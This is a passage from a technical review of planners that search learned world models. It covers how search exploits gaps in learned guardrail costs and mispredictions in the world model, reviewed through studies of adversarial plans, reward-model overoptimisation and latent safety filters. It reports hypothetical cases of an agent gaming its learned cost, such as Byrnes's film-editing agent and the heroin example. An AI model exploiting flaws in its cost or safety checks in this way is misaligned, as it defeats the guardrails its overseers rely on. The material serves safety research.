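| Total cost of the missed harmful plans | Planner picks one, 10 candidates | Planner picks one, 300 candidates |
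| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower than any safe plan | 9.6% | 95.1% |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 6.3% | 9.2% |
| Spread like the safe plans | 1% | 1% |
| Higher than any safe plan | almost 0% | almost 0% |

If harm is unrelated to task cost, a longer search adds no danger, because the chosen plan is still harmful 1% of the time, just as a random plan would be. The danger grows only if the harmful plans that the guardrail cost misses tend to have a low task cost. They often do, because designers need a guardrail cost mostly where the quickest way to the goal is dangerous. If the guardrail cost misses that hazard, the dangerous shortcut remains the plan with the lowest cost.

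The calculation assumes that candidates are independent, which is true only within the first round of the cross-entropy method. If a missed harmful plan is among the lowest-cost plans in that round, the next round is centred closer to it and probably contains more plans like it. If the first round contains none, the search may narrow around safe plans and never find one. Replanning gives the search more chances. A robot that considers 10 fresh candidates at each of 20 decisions draws 200 candidates, with an 87% chance that at least one is a missed harmful plan.

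The coverage bound can also account for selection. Suppose the planner scores only the final state of each plan. It can choose state s only if at least one of its N candidates ends there, which has probability at most N × q(s). Choosing the lowest-cost plan from 300 candidates can therefore multiply the error bound by 300.

The closest published theory concerns language models. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses a system that draws N answers from a language model and returns the one that an imperfect reward model rates highest. This is equivalent to one round of planning, except that a planner minimises cost instead of maximising reward. The paper bounds the shortfall between the returned answer and a good one by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows as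 √N × ε, where ε is the reward model's typical error on the language model's own answers. With ε = 0.02, and ignoring a constant factor, the second term rises from 0.06 at N = 10 to 0.35 at N = 300. The paper also proves that in some cases the shortfall does grow at about this rate.

Huang and colleagues propose a more pessimistic way to choose. Their algorithm accepts each candidate with a probability that rises with its score, which limits how strongly it can favour rare candidates with extreme scores. Its guarantee on average quality does not get worse as the number of candidates, N, grows, but a robot could still pick a plan with a missed hazard on any one occasion.

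*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows more generally that, on any sufficiently rich set of policies, two reward functions will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. This holds even among nearly optimal policies. So unless a faulty guardrail term leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, the total cost will favor some worse policy over a better one. The theorem does not show that a planner will find that policy or that the difference matters, and it assumes finite numbers of states and actions.

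The same paper proves a parallel result about prediction error in imperfect world models and derives a "safe horizon" within which the damage stays small. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most 1 percentage point for any event one step ahead. Then over an effective horizon of up to 11 steps, one policy can't be more than 1 unit of reward better than another in the model but more than 1 unit worse in reality. No such horizon protects against a coverage gap, because even a hazard one step away can have the wrong score.

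A planner's search produces unusual inputs in the course of ordinary work, without anyone intending harm, whereas a jailbreak needs a person to supply them. The planner also has the exact score of every candidate and uses it to choose the next batch, while someone attacking a chatbot usually sees only whether the model refuses. But the planner is limited to states its actions can bring about from the present one, and an attacker can type anything. A robot arm that plans a few small movements ahead can reach far fewer unusual states than an agent that can order parts and write software.

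### Byrnes's two generalization problems

Steven Byrnes applied this kind of reasoning to LeCun's design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). LeCun's paper does not say how to build the social terms of the intrinsic cost, so Byrnes supplied a method. People rate each frame of video from the robot's cameras from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether somebody nearby is in pain. Engineers train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost.

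This frozen network was trained on the labelled frames, so it may not generalize if the agent later perceives things quite unlike them. The critic has a separate generalization problem because it was trained on intrinsic costs from the agent's past and has to estimate the costs of plans that may be unlike anything the agent has done.

Byrnes argues that search makes both problems adversarial, with "the adversary being the AI itself". The example for the frozen network is an agent that enjoys films of happy people because they trigger a good score. When it starts editing its own films, it discovers that certain textures push the score far higher, although they have nothing to do with happiness. The example for the critic is an agent that considers a very wide range of plans, including new technologies. If the critic wrongly gives one odd plan a very low cost, a search for low-cost plans will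 tend to find it, and the agent will see it as a clever solution.

OpenAI had raised a similar worry about learned rewards in *Faulty reward functions*. Adversarial examples, inputs that a network gets badly wrong, could create regions of high reward that match no sensible goal. The post also describes how an agent could underestimate a cost without any strange input. An agent trained on racing games, where leaving the road carries a small penalty, might conclude that leaving the road is unimportant where the stakes are much higher.

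Another of Byrnes's examples is a specification error. An agent straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin, and they praise it. The network might score this exactly as its training implies, since the people are nearby, joyful and grateful, so wider coverage of the same five questions would not help.

Byrnes's argument is conceptual, and it is stronger when the planner can search more widely, so it applies more to an agent that can invent things than to an arm that moves a few centimetres at a time. Byrnes acknowledges that it also rests on a guess about how LeCun would build the cost. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, published in July 2026, Byrnes extended the concern to any system that chooses its actions by reinforcement learning or search, but mostly exempted today's language models because they still learn primarily by imitation. Byrnes does not consider the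 problem hopeless. *Reward Function Design* treats human social instincts as apparent proof that suitable reward functions exist, though nobody yet knows how to write one down.

### A frozen cost that reads a changing latent state

In the comments on Byrnes's 2023 post, a reader objected that the intrinsic cost takes the world model's latent variables as input, not raw video. Byrnes granted that this might help the frozen network generalize, but asked how an immutable cost could work if the latent variables keep changing as the world model learns.

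Suppose a latent state has two numbers, heat and distance from the hook, and the guardrail cost is high whenever the first number exceeds 0.5. A scorching towel close to the hook gives (0.9, 0.2), so the cost is high. After further training, the encoder outputs the two numbers in the opposite order, and the world model predicts them in that order too. Its predictions are as good as before, because the swap changes no distance between a predicted state and the actual one, so training does nothing to prevent it. But the first number for the same towel is now 0.2, so the guardrail cost is low even though the towel is scorching.

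The same holds for any reversible recoding R of the latent state. If the encoder's output changes from z to R(z), a guardrail cost g has to become g(R⁻¹(z)) to give the same scores. A fixed cost will score the same scene differently. Real networks are more likely to drift gradually than to swap two numbers, and gradual drift is harder to notice. This counts as a coverage gap because the prediction is right but the score is wrong, and it can occur even in a familiar scene and with a short search.

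Freezing the encoder, as Assran and colleagues did while they trained the robot predictor, avoids the drift, but a frozen encoder can't learn to represent a hazard it currently ignores. Another commenter on Byrnes's post suggested updating the world model very slowly, or only between versions of the system, so that there is time to update the cost and have people check it. The commenter thought the most abstract parts might have to stay nearly fixed for five years at a time.

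Byrnes added that latent variables are harder to label than video. If somebody feels physically well but is distressed, the right label might depend on which of these the latent state represents, and a person can't tell that from the numbers.

The forum post *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* is more hopeful that people can read latent states. An agent that plans explicitly has to represent what it is about to do, so people could check a plan for catastrophic states before the agent acts, provided they can interpret the world model. A commenter on the post doubted this, because the world model might be a "shifting inscrutable mess" in which nobody can reliably point to anything. An automatic check would also be a second guardrail cost, with its own coverage and drift problems.

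### Can a hardwired term be argued away?

No prompt can change the number a fixed function returns for a given input. LeCun's claim of safety by construction is well founded to that extent, and a hardwired term does solve the problem of competing objectives if it acts as a hard constraint. But hardwiring doesn't close the coverage gap. If a fixed cost doesn't penalise the hotplate, the planner can take the same shortcut every time. Byrnes's film-editing agent also leaves the network untouched and gets its good scores by changing the network's input.

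### Inheriting the world model's generalization

A more promising reply is that a guardrail cost may extend to hazards that nobody labelled if it reads the latent state of a model like V-JEPA 2, which was trained on a million hours of video, because it would not have to learn about the world from nothing. A small network trained on labelled clips can extract a lot of information from V-JEPA 2's encoder. With the encoder frozen, the network identified the action in 77.3% of clips in Something-Something v2, a test that depends on recognising motion. But the test clips resemble the small network's training data and have no hazard labels.

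Theory gives conditions under which the reply works. Suppose the true hazard cost is a weighted sum of the latent numbers. To learn the weights, the labelled data must vary in every direction of the latent space, which Che calls feature coverage. In ordinary supervised learning, a manageable number of examples is enough when both conditions hold, and the learned cost then also applies to states with no labels. This is consistent with the earlier result that no bound exists where p is zero, because that result assumed nothing about the form of the cost.

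The hotplate shows what can go wrong. Let one latent number be 1 if there is a flame and another be 1 if the towel scorches. In the training data, the two always occur together:

| Scene | Flame | Scorching | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Towel in a flame | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Towel on its hook | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any two weights that add up to 1 fit these labels perfectly. A towel on a hotplate scores 0 if all the weight is on flame, 1 if it is all on scorching, and 0.5 if it is split evenly, which may be too low to stop the planner from taking a shortcut. Adding examples of a lit burner with the towel at a safe distance, labelled 0, forces the weight on flame to 0 and the weight on scorching to 1. The cost then scores the hotplate correctly, even though the labelled data still contain no hotplate.

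A cost computed from the latent state can address cost underestimation if the world model represents the harm and the labels distinguish it from whatever usually accompanies it. It does not address specification error, because if every labeller ignores puddles, the cost will not learn to penalize them, even if the world model represents them well.

A cost fitted to real states may also transfer badly to the imagined states that a planner scores. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) found that a cost estimating progress towards a goal had 3% more error on imagined states than on real ones with one version of a world model, and 74% more with another. Feature coverage may also help a critic less than it helps a cost that scores present danger. Che reports that when a system must learn the long-run value of actions from fixed data, feature coverage does not guarantee success with a manageable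 amount of data, even if the value of every policy is a weighted sum of the features.

### Writing the rule by hand

A hand-written rule is not learned from labelled data, so it has no training distribution p for the planner to leave. "Keep the towel 30 cm from anything hotter than 100 °C" covers flames, hotplates and appliances that don't exist yet. Such a rule does not underestimate the cost of a hazard its designers have named, provided it receives the correct distance and temperature.

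But if those values come from a trained perception system, the coverage problem moves to that system. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer writes a reward in terms of terrain types that a classifier recognises. The robot meets lava, which was not in the classifier's training data. The classifier returns a meaningless label, so the reward is arbitrary and the robot may drive in, even though the reward rule is applied exactly as written.

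How well the reply works therefore depends on what the rule refers to. Each action in V-JEPA 2's robot version is a change in the position, orientation or grip of the arm's hand, so a planner can add up the commanded changes to check that the hand stays inside a permitted box, without using the learned predictor. A rule about a hot surface, a child's fingers or a full glass needs perception, and a rule about what will happen to them also needs the world model. Hand-written rules are also more prone to specification error than learned ones, because a learned cost may pick up some hazards from its examples that nobody thought to name.

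### Keeping the search among familiar states

Designers can also restrict the search by forbidding or penalizing unfamiliar plans, which keeps q from getting far from p in the bound. Assran and colleagues did a simple version of this when they limited each action to about 13 cm of movement, because larger actions were unlike the training data.

The failure that a limit to familiar states addresses depends on which component's data defines "familiar". Like the world model's uncertainty estimate, a limit based on the world model's data helps against prediction error but can miss a coverage gap. For example, if the robot has seen thousands of hotplates in unlabelled video, a novelty detector trained on that video will treat a scorched towel as familiar. To address the coverage gap, designers have to measure familiarity against the labelled examples used to train the guardrail cost.

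Keeping plans close to the training data is hard, even when the only goal is to avoid prediction error. Tian and colleagues found that limiting actions to the range of the training data removed only some of the bad plans, and that novelty scores on predicted states barely detected the bad plans.

A limit based on the labelled examples also makes the robot much less useful. The labelled set is the smaller of the two, so the robot would have to refuse many safe plans that its world model predicts correctly. Byrnes sees the beginnings of a good research direction in making an agent prefer familiar plans, but expects the obvious versions to cripple its ability to learn new things and do research. The same restriction could keep a household robot out of most kitchens it has not yet worked in.

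## Experiments on planners that search a learned latent space

Two studies from 2026 test planners of the kind LeCun describes. In one, the world model predicts well but the cost scores its predictions inaccurately. In the other, the cost is sound, but the search finds plans whose outcomes the world model predicts wrongly. The planners in both studies have a task cost but no guardrail cost. Every task runs in a small simulation, and failure means missing a goal rather than harming anyone. The studies can therefore show how a world model, a cost and a search interact, but not how often a planner would get past a real guardrail.

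### A latent distance that stops tracking true distance

In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, the independent researcher Joyjeet Singh studied LeWorldModel (LeWM), a small world model that LeCun co-developed. The task, TwoRoom, is to move a dot to a goal in an arena of two rooms with one door between them. The encoder turns a picture of the arena into a latent state of 192 numbers. The planner uses the cross-entropy method to search over plans of 25 steps, and scores each plan by

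task cost = ‖imagined final state − goal state‖²

which is the squared distance between two lists of numbers.

Singh's retrained copy of the model reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. The world model's errors grow as it predicts further ahead. To test whether this caused the drop, Singh gave it the actions from real recordings and compared its predicted states with the encoded frames. At 25 steps, which is as far as the planner looks, its error was 9% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. At 75 steps it was only 19%.

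Singh then tested the cost without planning, by encoding pictures of the dot in known positions and comparing the latent distances with the true distances.

| True distance (arena units) | Mean latent distance |
| --- | --- |
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Latent distance to the goal barely changes once the actual distance exceeds about 80 units, and it falls beyond about 120. A plan that ends 200 units from the goal therefore scores slightly better, on average, than one that ends 110 units away. Consistent with this, 26 of the 37 failed attempts at distant goals ended further from the goal than they started.

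The latent state contains the dot's position. A linear formula that Singh fitted to 350 latent states recovered the position in 150 others with an average error of 1.7 units. Singh therefore kept the encoder, the world model and the search, and replaced only the cost. One replacement uses the linear formula to estimate the dot's position in each of two states, then takes the distance between those positions. The other is a small neural network that estimates how many steps separate two states. Singh trained it on pairs of frames from the same recording, which supplied the labels.

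| Cost | Singh's copy, goals 25 steps away | Singh's copy, goals 100 steps away | Released model, goals 100 steps away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latent distance | 94% | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 92% | 88% | 70% |
| Learned step count | 98% | 98% | 34% |

On Singh's copy, planning works best with the learned step count, even though it tracks straight-line distance less closely than the decoded positions do. Its advantage is that it accounts for the wall, which the decoded positions don't. For pairs of points equally far apart, the estimated step count was 24% higher when the wall lay between them, while latent distance was 4% lower.

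The original cost belongs to the case in the four-case table where the prediction is right but the score is wrong, so it is the task-cost counterpart of a coverage gap. The score is wrong because the designers took a distance that works near the goal and applied it everywhere, not because they trained the cost on too narrow a set of labelled examples.

Singh ran 50 attempts for each figure and had only one training run per model, so the exact percentages are uncertain. An earlier paper, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026), gives a reason for caution. It reported a 39-point advantage for goals in the same room, using a test whose episodes were fixed in advance. The advantage fell to 13 points when the action scaling changed and reversed on another trained copy. Changing only how the test chose its goals, on the same 50 episodes, reduced the released model's success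 from 84% to 8%.

### Replications, including some with perfect prediction

*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness with more training runs. It trained a similar step-count cost for each of three separately trained copies of LeWM. Replacing the original cost with the learned one raised average success on distant TwoRoom goals from 7.0% to 96.7%. The same change raised success from 32.7% to 84.0% on PLDM, another latent world model. A cost trained on scrambled labels had 0% success on both models, so the gain came from the information in the labels.

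Latent distance works so badly because position occupies only two directions in the 192-dimensional latent space, and these contribute less than 1% of the squared distance between a predicted state and the goal. On a related test, the planner reached 90.8% of goals when it used only those two directions and 1.7% when it used all the others. With the original cost, a planner with over three times as many candidates and twice as many rounds still reached only 2.5%.

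*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) repaired the cost without training a network. It linked each latent state from the training data to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route through the links. This raised success on the furthest TwoRoom goals from 27% to 95%. On two harder tasks, success at the furthest goals rose by 16 percentage points for moving a cube with a robot arm and by 15 for pushing a T-shaped block.

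They then replaced the world model with the simulator, which predicts every outcome exactly. The new cost still outperformed latent distance. This is stronger evidence than Singh's that latent distance is a faulty cost, because Singh measured prediction error on recorded actions, and the planner may try actions that the model predicts less well.

Part of the problem would remain even with an accurate distance. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) gave a planner the simulator and the true distance of a robot's hand and objects from their targets. On 16 simulated robot-arm tasks, the planner looked five steps ahead and succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but 41% when it was twenty steps away. Good actions sometimes lead away from a target first, as when an arm goes around an object to grasp it. If the plan is too short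 to include the return, the planner scores the detour as a move away from the target.

This weakness matters less for a guardrail cost that depends only on whether a predicted state is dangerous now, because it does not have to measure progress towards a distant goal. A critic has a more similar problem, because it has to estimate costs beyond the end of the plan. So would a guardrail rule that used latent distance to check whether a towel was far enough from a flame.

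### A cost trained without doorways

Li and colleagues also ran the experiment that most closely resembles a coverage gap in a learned guardrail cost. They trained two versions of a cost on the true shortest-path length between positions in TwoRoom. Each version used 25,000 states and 50,000 pairs, and in about half the pairs the two states were on opposite sides of the wall. The two versions were intended to differ only in where their states came from.

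One version of the cost was trained only on states at least 95 pixels from the nearest door. For the other, half the training states were within 70 pixels of a door. With the same encoder, world model and search, the planner reached 0% of distant goals with the first cost and 100% with the second. The first cost's training data included many pairs of states whose shortest path went through the door, but no states near the door, where the planner needed correct scores.

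This result shows that a gap in a cost's training states can disable a planner whose world model works well enough to solve every problem. It comes from one trained model in one arena, and Li and colleagues created the gap deliberately. Costs trained on random samples of the recordings also reached 100%. Random sampling is easy when a simulator supplies the labels, but labelled examples of harm are scarce.

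The team also tested new layouts without retraining. The success rate with the learned cost was 70% and 44% for two new door positions along the same wall, and 0% when the wall was horizontal instead of vertical. These failures are harder to classify in the four-case table because the new layouts were outside the training data of both the world model and the cost.

### Why training on imagined states was not enough

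With the released model in Singh's study, the ranking of the two new costs was reversed. The planner reached 70% of distant goals with the linear cost and only 34% with the learned step count. Singh traced this to the step-count network, which was trained on encoded frames but receives imagined states during a search. The table shows the network's average error, in steps, on each kind of input.

| Model | Training states | Error on real states | Error on imagined states | Increase |
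| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singh's copy | Real | 12.5 | 12.9 | 3% |
| Released model | Real | 10.4 | 18.0 | 74% |
| Released model | Real and imagined | 7.4 | 8.2 | 11% |

The released model's one-step prediction error is about 3.5 times that of Singh's copy. The copy's predicted states stay close to real ones, so the cost still works on them. The released model's predicted states drift into parts of the latent space where the cost network had no training examples, and the network's output there can be almost anything.

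A linear formula is less sensitive to this drift. If W holds the formula's weights and the prediction is off by δ, then

decoded position(z + δ) = decoded position(z) + Wδ

The error grows only in proportion to the drift. Drift in 190 of the 192 independent directions has no effect, because the formula uses only the other two. The 70% success rate shows that the drifting states still contained much of the right information. The step-count network therefore failed partly because it scored usable predictions wrongly, even though prediction error triggered the failure.

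Training on both kinds of state cut the increase to 11%, but the network still planned badly, for reasons that are less obvious. Its average error was then lower than on Singh's copy, where planning reached 98%. One likely reason is that the imagined training states came from recorded actions. The planner tries thousands of other action sequences and keeps those with the lowest scores, so it may still find states that the network scores too low. Singh does not test this explanation, but it fits the coverage bound.

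This suggests training a guardrail cost on examples from the planner's own searches as well as from recorded behaviour, and testing a simple cost alongside a complex one. But a linear cost works only if the hazard is already easy to read from the latent state, as position is in TwoRoom.

### When a longer search makes the plan worse

A planner can also fail, even if its cost function is sound, when its search finds plans whose outcomes the world model mispredicts. Tian and colleagues tested this by executing the current plan after every round of search, which shows whether the plan itself improves or only its predicted score.

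Their clearest case is Wall, another task in which a dot has to get through a door. The world model, DINO-WM, predicts in the latent space of a pretrained image encoder. Across 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout, but the true cost, which is calculated with the same formula from the frame the simulator actually reaches, began to rise after round 11. The cost was correctly low for the imagined outcome, so this is prediction error in the four-case table.

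The team call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it reaches the goal but it fails when executed. To measure how often a search replaces a good plan with a bad one, they define

adversarial rate = problems solved in some round but failed by the final plan ÷ problems solved in some round

On the Wall task, the search found a working plan for 122 problems and then lost it on 64 of them (52%). The team tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. The loss rate was between 14% and 68% for seven of them and between 0% and 8% for the other six.

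A mismatch in the released training data caused the Wall result. The dot moves two units per unit of action in the pictures but only one in the stored positions. DINO-WM learned from both and underestimated the movement in position by half, and the search exploited this error with plans that used oversized actions. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions cut the adversarial rate to 5% and raised success to 82%. But the mislabelled positions can't explain LeWM's adversarial rates of 16% to 47% on other tasks, which use different data.

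The team executed 50 candidates from a given round and compared their predicted and true costs. At round 10, on average, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs. By round 20, this had fallen to 44%, so most of the predicted difference between the remaining candidates came from prediction error.

A world model can have a very small average error and still be badly wrong about one plan. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that a planner's shortfall is controlled by the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans it considers. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) adds that ordinary training rewards accurate predictions of what followed recorded actions, but a planner has to rank untried actions.

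The effect is not limited to searches that sample random plans. *CriticJEPA* (2026) examined a planner that follows the gradient of the predicted cost, on 720 planning problems. As it took more steps, predicted error kept dropping while the gap between predicted and true cost grew from 8.6 to 16.7. Writing ε for that gap,

predicted cost = true cost − ε

A change to the plan can therefore lower the predicted cost by lowering the true cost or by raising ε, and the gradient includes both effects.

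### Novelty scores that miss the bad plans

If adversarial plans led to strange predicted states, a novelty detector could reject them. Tian and colleagues took problems that the search had solved at some point and tested whether various scores could distinguish later plans that failed from those that still worked. They used AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random failing plan above a random working one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

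| Score | Wall | Cube |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the final predicted state to the nearest training state | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The scores perform poorly because the planner selects plans whose predicted states look like the goal, and an image of the goal is ordinary. In Cube, a task in which a simulated robot arm moves a cube, 95% of the adversarial plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real frame is. The error was in predicting that the planned actions would lead to that end state.

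Looking at the actions directly helped only a little. Scores based on action size reached 0.61 to 0.63 on Wall, where bad plans often used oversized actions, and at most 0.56 on Cube, where bad plans mostly did not. Limiting actions to the range of the training data cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 37% on Wall but left it at 16% on Cube.

### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues then tried a remedy that compares a plan's actions with its predicted states. They trained a small network on recorded data to estimate which action took the agent from one latent state to the next. During planning, the network estimates the action between each pair of consecutive states in an imagined trajectory, and the planner adds a penalty if the estimate differs from the planned action.

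The world models in this study predict one state for every block of five actions. Two states don't reveal the order of the actions between them, since moving right and then up ends in the same place as moving up and then right. The network therefore estimates only the sum of each block. For a plan with H blocks, the penalty is

r = (1/H) × Σ (sum estimated from the predicted states − planned sum)²

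and the planner minimises the predicted cost plus a weight times r.

Suppose a block's actions add up to 12 units to the right, but the predicted states show a movement that normally takes 6. The penalty for that block is (12 − 6)² = 36. If the planned actions add up to 6, the penalty is close to zero. The penalty only has to be larger for bad plans than for good ones, by enough to offset the bad plans' lower predicted cost.

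The table shows each planner's adversarial rate without the check, and the success of its final plan with and without the check. CEM is the cross-entropy method. MPPI averages random plans, giving more weight to those that better meet the planner's objective. JEPA-WM is a third world model, and LeCun co-authored all three.

| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
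| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM | PushT | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
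| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check improved all seven planners with high adversarial rates, five of them significantly. It did not significantly improve any of the other six, and most of those succeeded less often with it, so it is not a good default for every planner. It added at most 3.1% to planning time in the team's main tests.

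On Wall, the check also did better than a penalty on uncertainty. Penalising plans on which five versions of the predictor disagreed raised success from 39% to 61%, compared with 76% for the check. This penalty may miss errors that all five versions learned from the same mislabelled data.

Replanning from new observations also reduces the problem. With replanning, the check raised success on Wall only from 88% to 89%, partly because the standard procedure there stops each search after 10 rounds. On Cube, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%. These tasks allow a second attempt after a bad move, but a robot holding a towel over a flame may not get one.

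The check penalizes mismatches between planned actions and predicted states, so it can't make up for harmful states that the guardrail cost leaves out. If the world model correctly predicts that a towel will scorch, the actions match the states and the penalty stays near zero, whether or not the guardrail cost penalizes scorching.

### Planners that tolerate errors in the world model

Earlier work described the cross-entropy method as comparatively robust to model error, and the six low adversarial rates partly support that. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, provide more support by asking whether failed planners had searched too much or too little. They took problems with a known solution and scored that solution with the planner's cost. They call a case a search failure if the known solution scored better than every candidate they had recorded from the search, and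 a scoring failure if some candidate scored at least as well.

On PushT, the block-pushing task, 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM were search failures. This agrees with the low adversarial rates that Tian and colleagues found on this task. On Wall, 19 of 25 failures were search failures, which seems to conflict with the 52% adversarial rate.

Both results can be true, because a search may abandon a working plan for a bad one with a lower predicted cost and still miss a working plan whose predicted cost is lower than either. But the two studies imply different remedies. Jia and colleagues recommend more search or better starting points for such failures. When Tian and colleagues tripled the number of candidates on Wall, success rose from 39% to 45%, which was not a significant gain. Doubling the number of rounds reduced success to 28%.

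On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, prediction error was the main problem. When Jia and colleagues applied the cost to the real outcome, it separated successes from failures well, with an AUROC of 0.94, but on the predicted outcome it was close to chance, at 0.54. In one example, the model predicted an open door, but the real door stayed half open. Averaging the 30 most relevant human or scripted demonstrations, without using the model, solved 127 of 168 new tasks, compared with at most 87 when the model chose among demonstrations.

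Their theory explains when a longer search should be safe. Suppose the errors in predicted cost are random, with typical size σ, and unrelated to how good a plan is. If the planner picks the cheapest of N fixed candidates, then on average

shortfall ≤ 2σ × √(2 ln N)

This limit is 6.8σ for 300 candidates and 8.5σ for 9,000, so using 30 times as many candidates raises it by only a quarter. If σ is small compared with the difference between good and bad plans, the extra search does little damage. The cross-entropy method doesn't meet the assumption that the candidates are fixed, because each round's candidates depend on the last round's results. The errors on Wall weren't random either, since the model consistently underestimated movement.

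The same planner can move from one kind of failure to the other. When Jia and colleagues stored the PushT models at lower numerical precision and changed nothing else, most failures became scoring failures. A planner that has passed a test may therefore need retesting after a routine change such as compressing its world model.

Prediction errors also do less damage if the planner chooses among a few sensible plans. Alrasheed and colleagues had a trained robot policy propose eight action sequences at each step and used a world model only to pick the best. Success across 16 tasks rose from 65% with the policy alone to 77%, and did not fall on any task. On a subset of seven tasks, the benefit stopped growing at 16 proposals. A policy trained on careful demonstrations would probably propose few plans that drag a towel across a hotplate, but because this protection comes from imitation, it would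 fail if the demonstrations included no hotplates.

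## Robot experiments with learned failure detectors and hand-written limits

The planners in these simulations had a task cost but nothing to keep them away from harm. Robotics researchers have tested two forms of the missing component: a failure detector trained on labelled recordings, and a hand-written limit on a physical quantity, such as a distance, that a network decodes from the latent state.

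### How a latent safety filter works

A latent safety filter checks each action a robot is about to take and replaces it if necessary. The action can come from a planner, a trained policy or a person with a joystick. The filter combines a failure classifier, a value function and a fallback policy.

The failure classifier takes a latent state z and returns a margin ℓ(z), which is positive if the state is safe and negative if it counts as a failure. Researchers train it on recordings labeled safe or unsafe at every step, so it is a learned guardrail cost with the sign reversed.

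By the time the classifier detects a failure, it may be too late to prevent it. The value function V therefore estimates how close the robot will come to failure from now on, even if it does its best to avoid one:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}

Here z′ is the world model's prediction of the next state, and the maximum is over the actions the robot could take. LeCun's total cost adds up the guardrail costs along a trajectory, whereas V is based only on the lowest margin. Suppose a robot is swinging a towel towards a lit burner, and the margin is now 0.4. If the margin falls to 0.2 and then 0.1 under the best possible braking before the towel swings away, V is 0.1 and the robot can still avoid a failure. If the towel is moving faster and the margin falls to −0.2 even under the best possible braking, V is already −0.2, although no failure has happened yet.

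The filter uses the world model to predict the state that the proposed action leads to. If the value function V is above a small threshold in that state, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback policy chooses the action with the highest V. Researchers train V and the fallback policy by reinforcement learning on imagined states. This avoids many real failures, but passes the world model's errors on to the filter.

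### Predictions that leave the training data

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how such an error arises with a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car has to avoid two regions, one of which it never enters in the training recordings. When the world model predicted a drive into that region, the imagined car jumped out of it to a safe place. A value function trained on such wrong predictions learns that driving into the region is harmless.

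Their remedy is an ensemble, a group of networks that each predict the next latent state from the current state and action. The networks start from different random weights. They tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and to disagree elsewhere. Each network outputs a bell curve instead of a single prediction, which lets the researchers separate a lack of data from randomness in the world. The uncertainty score is

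u = H(average of the curves) − average of H(each curve)

where H measures how spread out a curve is. If all the networks predict the same wide curve, the two terms are equal and u is zero, because the outcome is random but the networks agree about how random it is. If they predict narrow curves in different places, the average is much more spread out than any one of them, and u is large.

The filter treats any predicted step with u above a threshold as a failure. Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration, which uses the scores of held-out examples to choose a cut-off with a statistical guarantee. For one task they held out 100 recordings. For each recording they found the value of u that only 5% of its steps exceeded, and they used the 96th smallest of these 100 values as the threshold. If a new recording comes from the same source, there is at least a 95% chance that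 no more than 5% of its steps will exceed the threshold.

This guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations. It doesn't set a minimum share of unfamiliar situations that the filter will catch, because the researchers had no unfamiliar examples to calibrate on.

### Plucking a block from a stack

In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The training data were 3,000 recordings of safe and unsafe attempts. The researchers then ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

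| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and high u | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and a cruder disagreement score | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding the uncertainty score reduced failures from 30% to 20%, but successes rose by only four points, and the rest of the difference was unfinished tasks. The cruder score, which does not separate out randomness, led to slightly fewer failures still, because the robot left so many tasks unfinished. A filter that never let the arm move would have no failures, so the failure rate means little without the success rate.

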